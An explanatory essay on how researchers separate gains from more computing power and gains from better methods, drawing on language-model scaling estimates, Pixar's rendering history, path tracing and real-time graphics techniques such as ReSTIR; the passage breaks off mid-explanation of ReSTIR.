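# Separating gains from computing power and gains from better algorithms in AI and graphics

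## What is being separated, and how it can be measured

A computer program can get better at a task because people run it with more computing power or find a better method. Usually both happen over the same years. Researchers try to work out how much each contributed, in fields that include film rendering, weather forecasting, chess and the training of language models (programs that learn to predict text and power chatbots). The answer affects who can repeat a result and how long a trend can last, because more computing power takes money, chips and electricity, while a better method costs little to copy once it is published.

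More computing power or faster research could explain the gains in one 2026 release. In April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The new model scored far higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's own scores, puts the jump at more than eight months of progress in two months. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd considers several possible causes. Anthropic may have raised its training budget by an unusual amount, since Mythos Preview costs about five times as much as Opus 4.6 and is therefore perhaps five times as large. If so, the company brought forward a gain that would have come later anyway, and it cannot keep raising the budget at that rate. Alternatively, AI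 tools may have helped Anthropic's researchers progress three times as fast, in which case the jump could be the start of a lasting acceleration. Todd doubts that they sped up this much. The score would look the same either way, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports no reliable figures for the computing power behind recent models, which would be needed to tell the two explanations apart.

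### Compute, methods and data

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs for a task. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Compute can grow through a hardware gain, when better machines perform more operations per second or per dollar, or through a spending gain, when somebody pays for more of the same machines or runs them for longer.

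An algorithmic gain is an improvement in method that gives the same result with less compute, or a better result with the same compute. A data gain comes from better training data, for instance when developers filter junk out of the web pages that a model learns from. Many studies count data gains as algorithmic because they measure algorithmic progress as a remainder. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which covers consulting, data-analysis and management tasks that people did with the help of language models, attributes about 56% of the fall in working time to larger training budgets and the other 44% to algorithms. That 44% is whatever compute did not explain, so it also includes what users learned about handling the models. Economists call such a remainder a Solow residual, the part of economic growth that measured inputs do not explain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024),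 in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, also acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish better data from better use of the data. An opinion piece in *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter from Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, calls algorithmic and data gains together "software progress" and says data may account for most of it.

For systems that learn, we can also separate training compute, which goes into building the model, from inference compute, which goes into each use of it. A common approximation for a language model's training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train. Inference compute used to be roughly fixed per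 word of output. Newer models can use much more by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, credit this with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. A test score can therefore rise with no change in training compute, and anyone who counts only training compute will attribute the whole rise to method.

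### How fast compute grows, and who pays for it

AI companies have increased their training compute in recent years mostly by spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models, meaning the most advanced of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. AI chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, and the cost of training by a factor of 3.5 a year. The product of these two factors is 5.2, close to the observed fivefold growth. On the logarithmic accounting explained below, better hardware accounts for about a quarter of the growth and higher spending for the rest.

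This calculation is rough because the periods differ and chip price-performance improved unevenly. Epoch AI found that price-performance was almost flat from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. The calculation also uses peak speeds from specification sheets, which real workloads seldom reach.

Another breakdown gives a similar result. Epoch AI attributed about 27% of the growth in training compute since 2018 to faster chips (1.41× a year), 41% to more chips per training run (1.69×) and 33% to longer runs (1.53×). Only the faster chips are a hardware gain, and they may cost more each. Longer runs are a gain from spending, and Epoch AI estimates that they waste resources beyond about nine months, a limit it expects frontier developers to reach around 2027.

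### Scaling laws and Elo ratings

To trade method against compute, one has to know what extra compute would have achieved on its own. In machine learning that knowledge comes from scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its data or its training compute. Ho and colleagues start from a widely used one:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token. E is the error that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited training text. The other two terms are the error due to the model's finite size, which shrinks as N grows, and the error due to the finite training text, which shrinks as D grows. Researchers estimate the constants E, A, B, α and β from finished training runs. Bengio and colleagues note that such relationships have held while model size grew by a factor of about a million, but they are patterns in past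 data and could fail at larger scales. The relationships also predict technical error, which may be a poor guide to how useful a model is.

Playing strength in games is usually measured by Elo rating, in which the difference between two players' ratings determines their expected scores. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% of the possible points in their games, whether both are beginners or both are champions. Extra compute raises ratings just as it lowers error, though the amount needed to gain each rating point changes.

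### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which compute would have to rise for the old method to match it. If the old method reaches some result with compute C and the new method reaches the same result with C/f(C), the gain is f(C). For example, if the old method needs 10²² FLOP and the new one needs 10²¹, the gain is 10.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, insist on writing the gain as a function of C, where earlier work mostly gave a single multiplier. On a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute, a single multiplier means the better method shifts the whole curve to the left by a constant distance. If the new curve is also steeper, the distance between the curves widens as compute grows, and no single number describes it. Such a change of method is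 a scale-dependent improvement. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence of one when they retrained old types of language model. The old method may also level off and never reach the new one's performance, in which case no finite factor exists.

In chess, the same improvement in play can correspond to very different compute-equivalent gains, depending on the compute budget. In the discussion under *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* by Christiano (2021), an experimenter who had tested chess programs at many speeds estimated that doubling compute adds about 70 Elo points on ordinary hardware. It adds about 300 points when the program has very little compute, and only about 30 after some ten further doublings. A new method that added 140 points at every budget would therefore equal two doublings on ordinary hardware, a compute-equivalent gain of 4. With very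 little compute, it would equal less than half a doubling, a gain of about 1.4. At the highest budget, it would equal nearly five doublings, a gain of about 25.

Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a stated older method, called the reference method. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP with a method 16 times as efficient as the reference has an effective compute of 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses the same idea to compare two models in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). It defines the progress between them as the increase in compute that would have been needed to match the better one without any new methods. METR asked forecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Either a rapid increase in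 chip purchases or the rapid invention of new methods could produce that growth.

The reference method has to be stated because the apparent rate of progress depends on it. Suppose a new method is always twice as efficient as its predecessor, and the predecessor's advantage over a much older method grows with compute. The new method's compute-equivalent gain over its predecessor stays at 2, but its gain over the older method rises as compute grows, even if nobody invents anything new.

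Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, raises a different problem for the definition. The opinion piece in *Gradient Updates* cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its larger teacher, BERT, using about 3% of the training compute. Those figures imply a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but the 3% leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. A gain in effective compute, in the ordinary sense, would also let developers both reach an existing level of ability with less compute and exceed it with the largest compute budget, whereas distillation provides only the first.

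### Why the shares are in logarithms

Suppose the compute behind a system rises 100-fold over four years, with a factor of 4 coming from better hardware and a factor of 25 from higher spending. If methods improve 16-fold over the same period, effective compute rises by a factor of 4 × 25 × 16 = 1,600.

| Source | Factor | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware gain | 4× | 2.00 | 19% |
| Spending gain | 25× | 4.64 | 44% |
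| Algorithmic gain | 16× | 4.00 | 38% |
| Effective compute | 1,600× | 10.64 | 100% |

The shares are calculated from the doublings, which are logarithms to base 2. Any other base gives the same shares, and they add up to 101 because of rounding. Logarithms turn multiplied factors into amounts that can be added, so each factor can be given a share of the total. With ordinary subtraction, the shares would depend on the order in which the factors were counted. If methods improve first, effective compute rises from 1 to 16, which is 15 of the total increase of 1,599, or less than 1%. If they improve last, effective compute rises from 100 to 1,600, and the same 16-fold improvement accounts for 94% of the increase. In logarithms, it counts as four doublings regardless of the order.

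Bengio and colleagues estimate that better algorithms yield a twofold to sixfold improvement each year. Training compute grows fivefold a year. The same calculation then gives an algorithmic share of 30% to 53%, so it is still unclear from current evidence which of the two contributes more.

These are shares of the growth in effective compute, which is an input. They apply to the result only where it rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Where returns diminish, early doublings improve the result more than later ones, so the shares again depend on whether gains from computing power or gains from algorithms are counted first.

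### When a program's worth depends on the machine

The four-year example assumed that methods were worth 16× regardless of hardware. Often they are not. Here are invented running times for an old and a new program on an old and a new machine, with all four combinations solving the same problem:

| | Old machine | New machine | Gain from the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old program | 1,000 s | 50 s | 20× |
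| New program | 100 s | 2 s | 50× |
| Gain from the program | 10× | 25× | 500× together |

The new program gives a 10× gain on the old machine and a 25× gain on the new one, perhaps because its programmers designed it for many processors working at once, which the old machine lacked. The total gain from changing both is 500×, but the program's share depends on which change we count first, and neither order is the correct one. If we change the program first, it contributes 10× and the machine then contributes 50×, so the program accounts for 37% of the total on a logarithmic scale. If we change the machine first, it contributes 20× and the program then contributes 25×, which raises the program's share to 52%.

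The Shapley method produces a single answer by averaging over the possible orders. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players according to what each adds on average across every order in which they could join. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied it to image classification programs. They had three factors (algorithms, compute and data), hence six orders, and they point out that no other rule satisfies certain reasonable conditions all at once. The table has only two orders. The program's average gain is the square root of 10 × 25, about 15.8×, and the machine's is the square root of 20 × 50, about 31.6×. These multiply to 500, and the shares are 44% and 56%.

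The average does not show the interaction between the two improvements. Together they give 2.5 times the 200× expected from multiplying their separate gains of 10× and 20×. The Shapley method splits this extra factor evenly between them. A program worth 15.8× on both machines would therefore get the same 44%, although the actual new program gives only 10× on the old machine. Christiano treats the extra factor as a third cause, the adaptation of software to bigger computers, separate from better software and bigger computers themselves. A prediction of what more research would achieve on fixed hardware should leave that part out.

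### Four ways to take the measurement

A crossover experiment fills in a table like the one above with results from real programs. Christiano proposed one for chess and offered up to $10,000 for a clean version. The experimenter would find how little compute a modern program needs to beat an old champion running on its original hardware, and then how much compute the old program needs to match the modern one running on modern hardware. Each comparison gives a ratio of compute, and the difference between the two ratios directly measures adaptation to bigger machines. Making the comparison fair is difficult. Christiano wanted the modern program limited to the old machine's memory and run without the libraries of openings and endgames that large computers had worked out in advance, since these would indirectly give it the benefit of modern compute.

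Another approach is to fix a performance threshold, such as a certain accuracy on a certain test, and find the least compute that has reached it in each year. This gives the compute saving in FLOP without assuming a formula that links compute to performance. But the result depends heavily on the threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu explain that an easy threshold makes methods look unimportant, because early models could have reached it with moderately more compute, while a hard one makes them appear responsible for nearly all the progress, because early models might not have reached it with any amount of compute.

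Regression can use all published results, rather than only the model that reaches a given level of performance with the least compute. Ho and colleagues modify the scaling law above so that a model's effective size grows with its publication date. They replace N with N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀)), where Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year and α′ is a rate estimated from the data. They treat D in the same way. A later model is thus treated as if it were larger and trained on more text than it really was. Since compute is proportional to N times D, the two growth rates add. If effective size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8. This approach can use hundreds of models without the expense of retraining them; Ho and colleagues had about 230. Its weakness is that budgets grew and methods improved over the same years, so the data provide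 little basis for separating their effects.

The remaining design is to train the models again. In an ablation, researchers remove one component of a method, or replace it with its older equivalent, and measure how much performance drops. Gundlach and colleagues did this with language models, using the same training text throughout. Because the researchers choose what changes, they can attribute a difference to a particular component, which neither a threshold nor a regression allows. Such experiments are small because training is expensive. The largest models that Gundlach and colleagues trained had about 29 million parameters, so their conclusions about 2023 compute budgets depend on extrapolating the fitted curves across several orders of magnitude.

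## Film rendering: better pictures at a constant rendering time

Rendering a film frame again takes far less computation than retraining a language model. Rendering is the computation that turns a description of a scene (its shapes, materials, lights and camera) into a picture, and anyone with the scene files can repeat it with another program or on another machine. Film studios have little reason to do so, because they buy faster machines to make more complicated pictures. Their records therefore mostly cover different scenes rendered by different programs on different computers.

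In the 1980s the graphics researcher Jim Blinn stated this pattern as a law: "as technology advances, rendering time remains constant." The textbook *Physically Based Rendering* explains the law by the limits on a studio's computing time. A feature film has over a hundred thousand frames and a deadline, so each frame can take only so long to render, and the studio wants better pictures than its machines can yet produce in that time. When faster machines arrive, artists add detail and programmers simulate light more accurately, until a frame again takes as long as the schedule permits.

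As a rough model, suppose that a frame takes time T = wk/s, where w is the amount of detail in the scene, k is the number of operations the method uses per unit of detail, and s is the number of operations the machine performs per second. If the studio holds T fixed, it can render detail w = Ts/k. A machine ten times as fast allows ten times the detail, and so does a method that uses a tenth of the operations per unit of detail. The picture improves by the same amount in both cases and the rendering time stays the same, so we can't work out from them how much the method improved.

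Pixar's films show how stable rendering time has been. *Toy Story* (1995), the first feature film made entirely by computer, had 114,000 frames of 1,536 by 922 pixels. According to TechRadar's *25 years of magic*, 117 Sun workstations rendered them, and a frame took up to 30 hours. That must have been an extreme, because at 30 hours for every frame, with each workstation rendering one frame at a time, the job would have lasted more than three years. For *Monsters University* (2013), Pixar had 2,000 machines with a total of 24,000 processor cores, and rendering still took two years, according to a Pixar scientist in No Film School's *What We Can Learn from Pixar's 24,000-Core Supercomputer*. A single frame took about 24 hours, according to No Film School. If each frame was rendered alone on one machine, with an average of 12 cores, it took 288 core-hours.

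Part of the increase was a spending gain. Pixar used around 3,000 processors each for *The Incredibles* and *Cars* in the mid-2000s and around 20,000 for *Monsters University* and *Inside Out*, according to its technical lighting director, Angelique Reisch, cited in Vanian (2015), *How Pixar brings its animated movies to life*. Over roughly the same period, the monster Sulley went from 1.1 million hairs in *Monsters, Inc.* (2001) to 5.5 million in *Monsters University* (2013). Vanian credits the computers for the extra hair, but the methods for drawing and lighting fur also changed between the two films, and we can't tell from hair counts how much each contributed. To separate them, Pixar would have to render the 2013 fur with the 2001 program on a 2013 machine.

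### The depth buffer and cheap memory

A method can also go unused for years because computers lack something other than speed. A basic problem in rendering is working out which surfaces are hidden from the camera by others. A depth buffer, or z-buffer, solves it with two arrays that each have one entry per pixel. One array stores the pixel's colour, and the other stores the distance to the nearest surface drawn there so far. The program takes the polygons (flat faces) of the scene in any order. At every pixel that a polygon covers, it computes the polygon's distance from the camera and overwrites both entries if that distance is smaller than the stored one. After the last polygon, the colour array contains the finished picture.

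In 1974, Sutherland, Sproull and Schumacker, in *A Characterization of Ten Hidden-Surface Algorithms*, gave this method a few lines in an appendix, as a form of brute force open to anyone with a large memory. The appendix estimates what each method would cost on three invented scenes, with 100, 2,500 and 60,000 faces turned towards the viewer. Sutherland and colleagues counted the steps and weighted them by difficulty, from 1 for comparing two numbers to about 100 for the most complicated geometric tests. Some of their totals, in millions of units, were:

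| Method | 100 faces | 2,500 faces | 60,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every edge against every object (Roberts) | 2.4 | 510 | 31,000 |
| Sort all faces by depth (Newell and others) | 0.14 | 1.4 | 71 |
| Sort faces along each line of the picture (Romney and others) | 0.77 | 2.9 | 14 |
| Brute force, checking every face at every pixel | 2,500 | 62,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Brute force with a depth buffer | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

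The depth buffer takes the same amount of work in all three scenes because Sutherland and colleagues assumed that an average of three faces overlap at each pixel. With 250,000 pixels, three faces at each and 10 units of work per face, the total is 7.5 million units. Adding faces doesn't change this total as long as the faces shrink in proportion. This stops being true once faces are smaller than a pixel, since the program still has to handle each of them. The depth buffer takes over 50 times as much work as the most efficient method on the simplest scene, but about half as much as the next-best method on the most complex one.

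Sutherland and colleagues called their figures crude and trusted only differences of a hundredfold or more, so the difference between 7.5 and 14 does not show that the depth buffer was better. The growth rates are more reliable. As the number of faces rises 600-fold, the computation needed rises about 500-fold for sorting by depth and 18-fold for sorting along each line, but does not change for the depth buffer. On the simplest scene, most published methods needed between 0.5 and 4 million units of computation. Sutherland and colleagues suspected that this range was narrow because most demonstration programs of the time used scenes of about this size, and a method that needed far more computation on them would have been abandoned before it was published. If so, the computers of the time had influenced which methods were available to compare.

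Their estimates left out the cost of memory, which was the main obstacle. A video picture had some 300,000 pixels with three colour values each, so the colour array took up about 900,000 bytes when a megabyte was expensive. Five years later, Fuchs and Johnson (1979), in *An Expandable Multiprocessor Architecture for Video Graphics*, wrote that programmers seldom used the depth buffer, because few systems had room for two such arrays and because it computes every pixel of every polygon, including the hidden ones. They argued that neither reason would last. With about three faces per pixel, computing the hidden ones increases the work at most about threefold, which cheap circuits were making affordable. Since the method handles each polygon separately, many small processors could also divide the pixels among them.

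Memory became cheap, and the depth buffer is now standard in graphics chips. Its success fits the computer scientist Richard Sutton's later argument that simple, general methods win as computing power grows. The method hardly changed after its invention, so dating its contribution to that year would be misleading. But larger memory would have done little for Roberts's method, and most of the gain came from having both the depth buffer and enough memory to use it. A count of arithmetic operations would also miss the cause, because it doesn't measure memory.

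### Why film waited for path tracing

Film studios had the same shortage of memory on a larger scale. For decades most of them used Reyes, the method behind *Toy Story*. *The Path to Path-Traced Movies* (Christensen and Jarosz, 2016) describes how it works. Reyes cuts each surface into a grid of tiny polygons, computes their colours and then projects them onto the screen. It needs only about one colour calculation per pixel, even though it tests visibility at 16 to 64 points per pixel to smooth edges. It can also smear the computed colours across pixels to imitate motion blur. Reyes renders the picture one small tile at a time, loading each object when it reaches a tile containing it and deleting it from memory afterwards, so the whole scene never has to fit in memory at once.

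The drawback was that Reyes on its own could not compute light bouncing between objects. A white carpet beside a red wall looks pink, and to compute that pink the program needs the wall in memory while it colours the carpet. Lighting artists placed extra lamps by hand to imitate the bounced light, and the program had to prepare shadows and reflections in separate passes. According to *Physically Based Rendering*, film-makers with limited memory chose detailed shapes and textures over accurate light.

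Path tracing simulates the bounces directly:

1. Send a ray from the camera through a pixel and find the first surface it hits.
2. Pick a random point on a light source and send a shadow ray towards it. If nothing is in the way, add the light that the surface reflects towards the camera.
3. Pick a new direction at random, according to the material. Chrome reflects the ray in the mirror direction, while a matte wall may scatter it almost anywhere.
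4. Follow the new ray to the next surface and repeat steps 2 and 3, reducing each contribution by the light lost at every bounce. Stop when the ray leaves the scene, reaches a set number of bounces or loses a random draw.
5. Average the results of many such paths to get the pixel's colour.

Because the paths are random, two neighbouring pixels on a plain wall can come out different, which the viewer sees as grain, or noise. Averaging more paths reduces the noise.

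James Kajiya introduced the method to computer graphics in 1986. His 256-by-256-pixel picture of two spheres took 7 hours, or about 0.4 seconds per pixel, on an IBM 4341, a computer that cost roughly $280,000 when it came out. Christensen and Jarosz assume that a 90-minute film has 130,000 frames of about two million pixels each. At Kajiya's speed, a single frame of a scene as simple as his would have taken nine days, and the whole film about 3,200 years.

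Slow rendering was only part of the reason studios took so long to adopt path tracing. In 2001, the programmer Marcos Fajardo showed pictures from an early version of his path tracer, Arnold, with detailed shapes, textures and bounced light. Each took tens of minutes to render, well within what studios allowed, though the scenes were simpler than those in films. *Monster House*, the first feature film rendered with path tracing, followed in 2006. Its makers left out motion blur, partly to imitate stop-motion animation and partly to avoid noise. Most studios switched later. Christensen and Jarosz attribute the delay to memory and computing demands and to the enormous effort of rebuilding production systems around a new renderer.

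Stopgap methods also delayed the switch to path tracing. One of them, point-based global illumination, replaces the lit surfaces with a cloud of coloured points and collects bounced light from it. It uses little memory and produces no noise, and studios used it in more than sixty films. c0de517e's *Recollecting the history of offline rendering*, a graphics programmer's history from January 2025, still describes the delay as puzzling, because hobbyists were already running simpler forms of ray tracing in the 1980s on home computers that could barely handle decimal numbers. The history suggests that path tracing needed both faster hardware and practical tricks for reducing noise, some of which researchers had neglected or not widely published.

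### Noise per unit of time

With path tracing, we can measure the gain from a better method much more exactly than with most software. If single paths through a pixel vary with standard deviation σ, the average of N independent paths has a standard error of σ/√N. Computing time is proportional to N, so we can calculate how much extra compute reduces noise when the method stays the same. A computer 100 times as fast cuts noise by a factor of 10 in the same time.

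Graphics researchers therefore define the efficiency of a method as 1/(V × t), where V is the variance of its result (the square of the standard error) and t is the time it takes. Suppose a new way of choosing paths has an eighth of the variance per path, but each path takes twice as long. It needs one eighth as many paths for the same noise, so it finishes in a quarter of the time. A computer four times as fast would give the same speedup, so the method's compute-equivalent gain is 4.

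In this case the gain does not depend on the number of sampled paths, N. Both methods have variance proportional to 1/N, so the ratio of their variances is the same for a quick preview and a final frame. Purely random paths, however, clump together and leave gaps, and spacing them more evenly can make the error fall faster than 1/√N. The gain then grows with N, which makes it a scale-dependent improvement.

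Most of the progress came from choosing paths more cleverly. Importance sampling sends more paths where they are likely to matter, such as towards a bright lamp. On a shiny surface, it can be better to follow the directions in which the material reflects, and on a dull one, to aim at the lamp. In 1995, Eric Veach and Leonidas Guibas found a way to combine both strategies and keep the advantages of each. *Physically Based Rendering* describes Veach's improvements as critical to the adoption of these methods. This follows the logic of Blinn's law, since studios had limited time for each frame and could only use methods that fit within it.

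Christensen and Jarosz write that efficient sampling reduces noise "by orders of magnitude", and they credit better algorithms and faster computers together for making path tracing practical. They do not say how much each contributed, and the size of the gain from sampling depends on what they mean by noise. A tenfold reduction is equivalent to a hundredfold increase in compute if noise means the standard error, but only a tenfold increase if it means the variance.

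An equal-time comparison avoids that ambiguity by giving both methods the same machine and the same amount of time. Christensen and Jarosz compared ordinary path tracing with a bidirectional version, which also traces paths outward from the lights and connects them to the paths from the camera. Their test scene was a box whose only lamp sat inside a wall fitting that blocked most of its direct light. In the time that ordinary path tracing took for 2,048 samples per pixel, the bidirectional version completed only 600. Each bidirectional sample therefore took about 3.4 times as long, so the variance per sample had to be about 3.4 times lower for the two pictures to be equally noisy. The bidirectional picture had much less noise, so the reduction in variance was larger than that. Calculating a compute-equivalent gain would require measuring the variance in both pictures, or running ordinary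 path tracing until its picture was as clean as the bidirectional one.

The result also depends on the scene. The test used an almost hidden lamp, which ordinary path tracing has trouble finding, so it favoured the bidirectional version. In film scenes, the bidirectional version's extra paths need surface textures in a scattered order, and the machine loses time fetching them from storage. An equal-time test on a simple box does not include this delay, just as the 1974 estimates left out the cost of memory. Pixar's newest renderer still traces paths from the camera only.

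### Removing noise after rendering

Extra samples help less and less as a picture gets cleaner. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 samples takes three times as long as the first 1,000 took and only halves the remaining noise. Denoising programs replace these extra samples by averaging each pixel with its neighbours. Plain averaging would blur edges and textures, so a film denoiser also uses information from the renderer about each pixel, such as the surface's distance, orientation, colour and motion, and the estimated variance. It can then average across a noisy wall and stop at the wall's edge. It can also use neighbouring frames.

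If a denoised picture with 256 samples looks as good as an untreated one with 4,096, the denoiser has a compute-equivalent gain of 16, before counting the time it takes to run. But variance alone is no longer a fair measure of quality, because a denoiser can blur away real detail and leave a smooth but wrong picture. The error is now the variance plus the square of the bias, which is the error that remains however many pictures one averages. As samples increase, the untreated picture approaches the correct one, so the denoiser's advantage shrinks and may disappear. The gain is largest when compute is scarce, which is one reason neural denoisers matter so much for ray tracing in games.

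### An old and a new renderer on the same machine

Pixar has run something close to a crossover experiment on its own software. RenderMan, the studio's renderer, used a path tracer called RIS for about a decade. Christensen, Fong and colleagues (2025), in *RenderMan XPU*, describe a complete rewrite that can use ordinary processors (CPUs), graphics processors (GPUs) or both at once. They rendered the same scenes with both programs. For one of these, a child's bedroom with 1,024 samples per pixel, the speeds relative to the old program on a CPU were:

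| | CPU | GPU | CPU and GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old renderer (RIS) | 1× | cannot run | 1× (the GPU is idle) |
| New renderer (XPU) | 2.3× | 8.0× | 9.9× |

The new program gives a 2.3× gain on the old machine. Adding a GPU then gives another 4.3×, so the program accounts for 36% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. If we add the GPU first, it contributes nothing because the old program cannot use it, and the new program then accounts for the whole 9.9×. The Shapley average of the two orders gives the program 68%, but this number is not very informative because most of the gain requires both the new program and the GPU.

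Across Pixar's test scenes, the gain from software alone was typically 1.8× to 2.3×. The new program achieves this mainly by sorting rays and grouping similar work, so the processor spends less time waiting for data and can perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Little of the gain comes from choosing better paths. Christensen and colleagues designed the program from the start to run fast on both CPUs and GPUs. A FLOP count might show almost no gain, because the program may do nearly the same arithmetic in less time.

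AMD's *From Independent Artist to Production Scale* (2026) gives more recent figures from Pixar, which allow a comparison between a new renderer and newer hardware. On a sequence from *Toy Story 5*, the new renderer was up to twice as fast on CPUs alone and up to four times as fast with GPUs added. Moving to the next generation of AMD's CPUs gave up to 22% more speed with the same number of cores, but the newer chips also have more cores. Pixar's workstations went from 31 cores per artist to 47, and the studio found that speed rose almost in proportion to the core count. Together, the faster cores and the higher core count give a speedup of about 1.85×, nearly as much as the new renderer gave on CPUs alone. All of these figures are best cases, published on the website of AMD, which sells the chips.

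### Artists' time

Christensen and Jarosz acknowledge that path tracing is not necessarily the fastest way to produce a finished film frame with bounced light, and that most studios that switched to it had to spend heavily on extra computers. They say the saving in working hours was worth more than the hardware. So for some frames, the compute-equivalent gain of path tracing over the older methods may have been below 1, even though adopting it was the right decision.

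The savings came from several stages of the work. Lighting artists no longer had to place lamps by hand to imitate bounced light. In *Inside Out*, the character Joy glows, and her light has to fall on everything near her as she moves. Vanian reports that Reisch told an engineering conference the software now worked this out automatically, which she called a "huge efficiency" gain. Materials also became easier to reuse. Under the older methods, an artist could adjust an object to look right in one room and find that it looked completely wrong in another, because its surface reflected more or less light than a real one would.

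Path tracing also has essentially one quality setting, the number of samples per pixel. Older methods had many, and c0de517e recalls that artists often discovered a bad setting only when the render finished. A path tracer shows a grainy version of the whole picture within moments and keeps refining it. Studios can render a sequence overnight, review it in the morning and, if they approve it, continue rendering from the same samples.

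Enderton and Wexler argue in *The Workflow Scale* that such changes in how artists work matter more than moderate speed-ups. They divide response times into ranges within which an artist works in much the same way. A program that cuts the wait from ten hours to two still leaves the artist waiting for most of the afternoon, and by Blinn's law, growing scenes soon use up the time saved. One that cuts it from minutes to a second may let the artist try out ideas continuously. On this view, a fivefold gain can be worth very little or a great deal, depending on whether it moves the response time into a different range. Measures of compute do not capture that difference or the wages saved.

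### Whether Blinn's law has a limit

Jon Peddie, an analyst of the graphics industry, asked several practitioners for SIGGRAPH's *Do We Have Enough Shaders?* (2024) whether there is a point at which pictures will be good enough and faster machines will shorten rendering times. He had asked Blinn earlier, who replied, "Well, of course, but you and I won't find it." Frédéric Servant, who directs engineering at the software company Autodesk, reported that an earlier generation of GPUs had brought a threefold speed-up on some scenes and doubted that the limit was near. He added that real film scenes need far more work per surface than the scenes in his tests. Darwesh Singh, whose company designs a competing type of graphics chip, said that it is hard to keep tens of thousands of cores busy and that the memory to feed them is expensive.

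Most of these people sell renderers or hardware, so they unsurprisingly expect demand to continue. Tim Sweeney, the head of the game company Epic Games, gives a more useful answer because he distinguishes between parts of the picture. He says he could easily use ten times the computing power for resolution, lighting and fine geometry. But he thinks even an infinitely fast GPU would not be enough for convincing human faces and movement, because nobody has the right algorithms. He expects AI trained on recordings of people to solve this problem, perhaps by the end of the decade and perhaps on today's GPUs. If he is right, the compute-equivalent gain of such a method would be infinite for faces, because current methods could not match it with any amount of computing power.

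Rendering time could also stay constant after the pictures have stopped visibly improving. Christensen and colleagues found that many of Pixar's recent models consist of surface pieces smaller than a pixel. A strand of short fur often has tens of control points but is only a few pixels long on screen. Some of that detail would show in a close-up, and simplifying a model for every shot takes an artist's time, so it may be cheaper to process all of it. In that case, the extra computing power saves labour without improving the picture.

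## Real-time and learned graphics: what a frame rate measures

A film frame can take a day to render. A game running at 60 frames a second has 16.7 milliseconds for each frame, and it can't render them in advance because the player's next move changes the picture. Blinn's law holds strictly for games, since the screen fixes the rendering time and a method has to run on the GPUs that players own. A higher frame rate on the same machine, at the same picture quality, meant a better method until games began to display frames that the GPU had not rendered.

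### What faster hardware contributed

Reviewers isolate the hardware gain by running the same games at the same settings on successive GPUs. KitGuru's *Nvidia RTX 5070 Review* (2025) found the RTX 5070 55% faster than its 2020 counterpart, the RTX 3070, across 12 games without ray tracing, and 72% faster across eight games with it. Over about four and a half years, those gains work out to roughly 10% and 13% a year. Earlier steps were larger. In one shooting game, the hardware-testing website TechSpot measured 109 frames a second on an RTX 2070 and 161 on an RTX 3070, a gain of 48% in a single generation.

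GPU makers have improved some parts of the chip more than others. According to Nvidia's *CES 2025 Highlights Deck* (2025), the newest generation has 1.5 times the previous one's throughput for ordinary shading, twice for ray tracing and three times for AI. The ray-tracing units are circuits that mainly test which surface a ray hits. They made path tracing possible in games, but with only a few rays per pixel, whereas a film might use a thousand or more. Programmers therefore needed methods that get more information from each ray.

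### Reusing samples across pixels and frames

One such method deals with scenes that have very many lamps. If a path tracer picks among a million lamps at random and can afford only a few shadow rays, most of them go to lamps that contribute almost nothing to the pixel. Bitterli, Wyman and colleagues (2020), in *Spatiotemporal reservoir resampling for real-time ray tracing with dynamic direct lighting*, introduced a method called ReSTIR that lets pixels share what they have found out about which lamps matter:

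1. For each pixel, pick 32 candidate points on lamps, choosing powerful lamps more often.
2. Give each candidate a weight, w = p̂/p. Here p is the probability density with which the program picked the point, and p̂ is the light it would contribute to the pixel if nothing stood in the way. Computing p̂ needs no ray.
3. Go through the candidates one at a time and keep only one. Each new candidate replaces the current one with a probability equal to its own weight divided by the sum of all weights so far. The stored candidate, together with a summary of the weights, is the pixel's reservoir.
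4. Send a shadow ray to the surviving candidate and discard it if something blocks the light.
5. Find where the same surface appeared in the previous frame, and merge that pixel's reservoir with the current one.
6. Merge the result with the reservoirs of a few random pixels nearby.
7. Compute the pixel's colour from the final survivor, correcting for how likely the program was to select it.

Suppose three candidates have weights 1, 3 and 4. The program stores the first. The second replaces it with probability 3/4, and then the third replaces whichever is stored with probability 4/8. The candidates' chances of being the one kept are 1/8, 3/8 and 4/8, in proportion to their weights, even though the program never stores more than one at a time.

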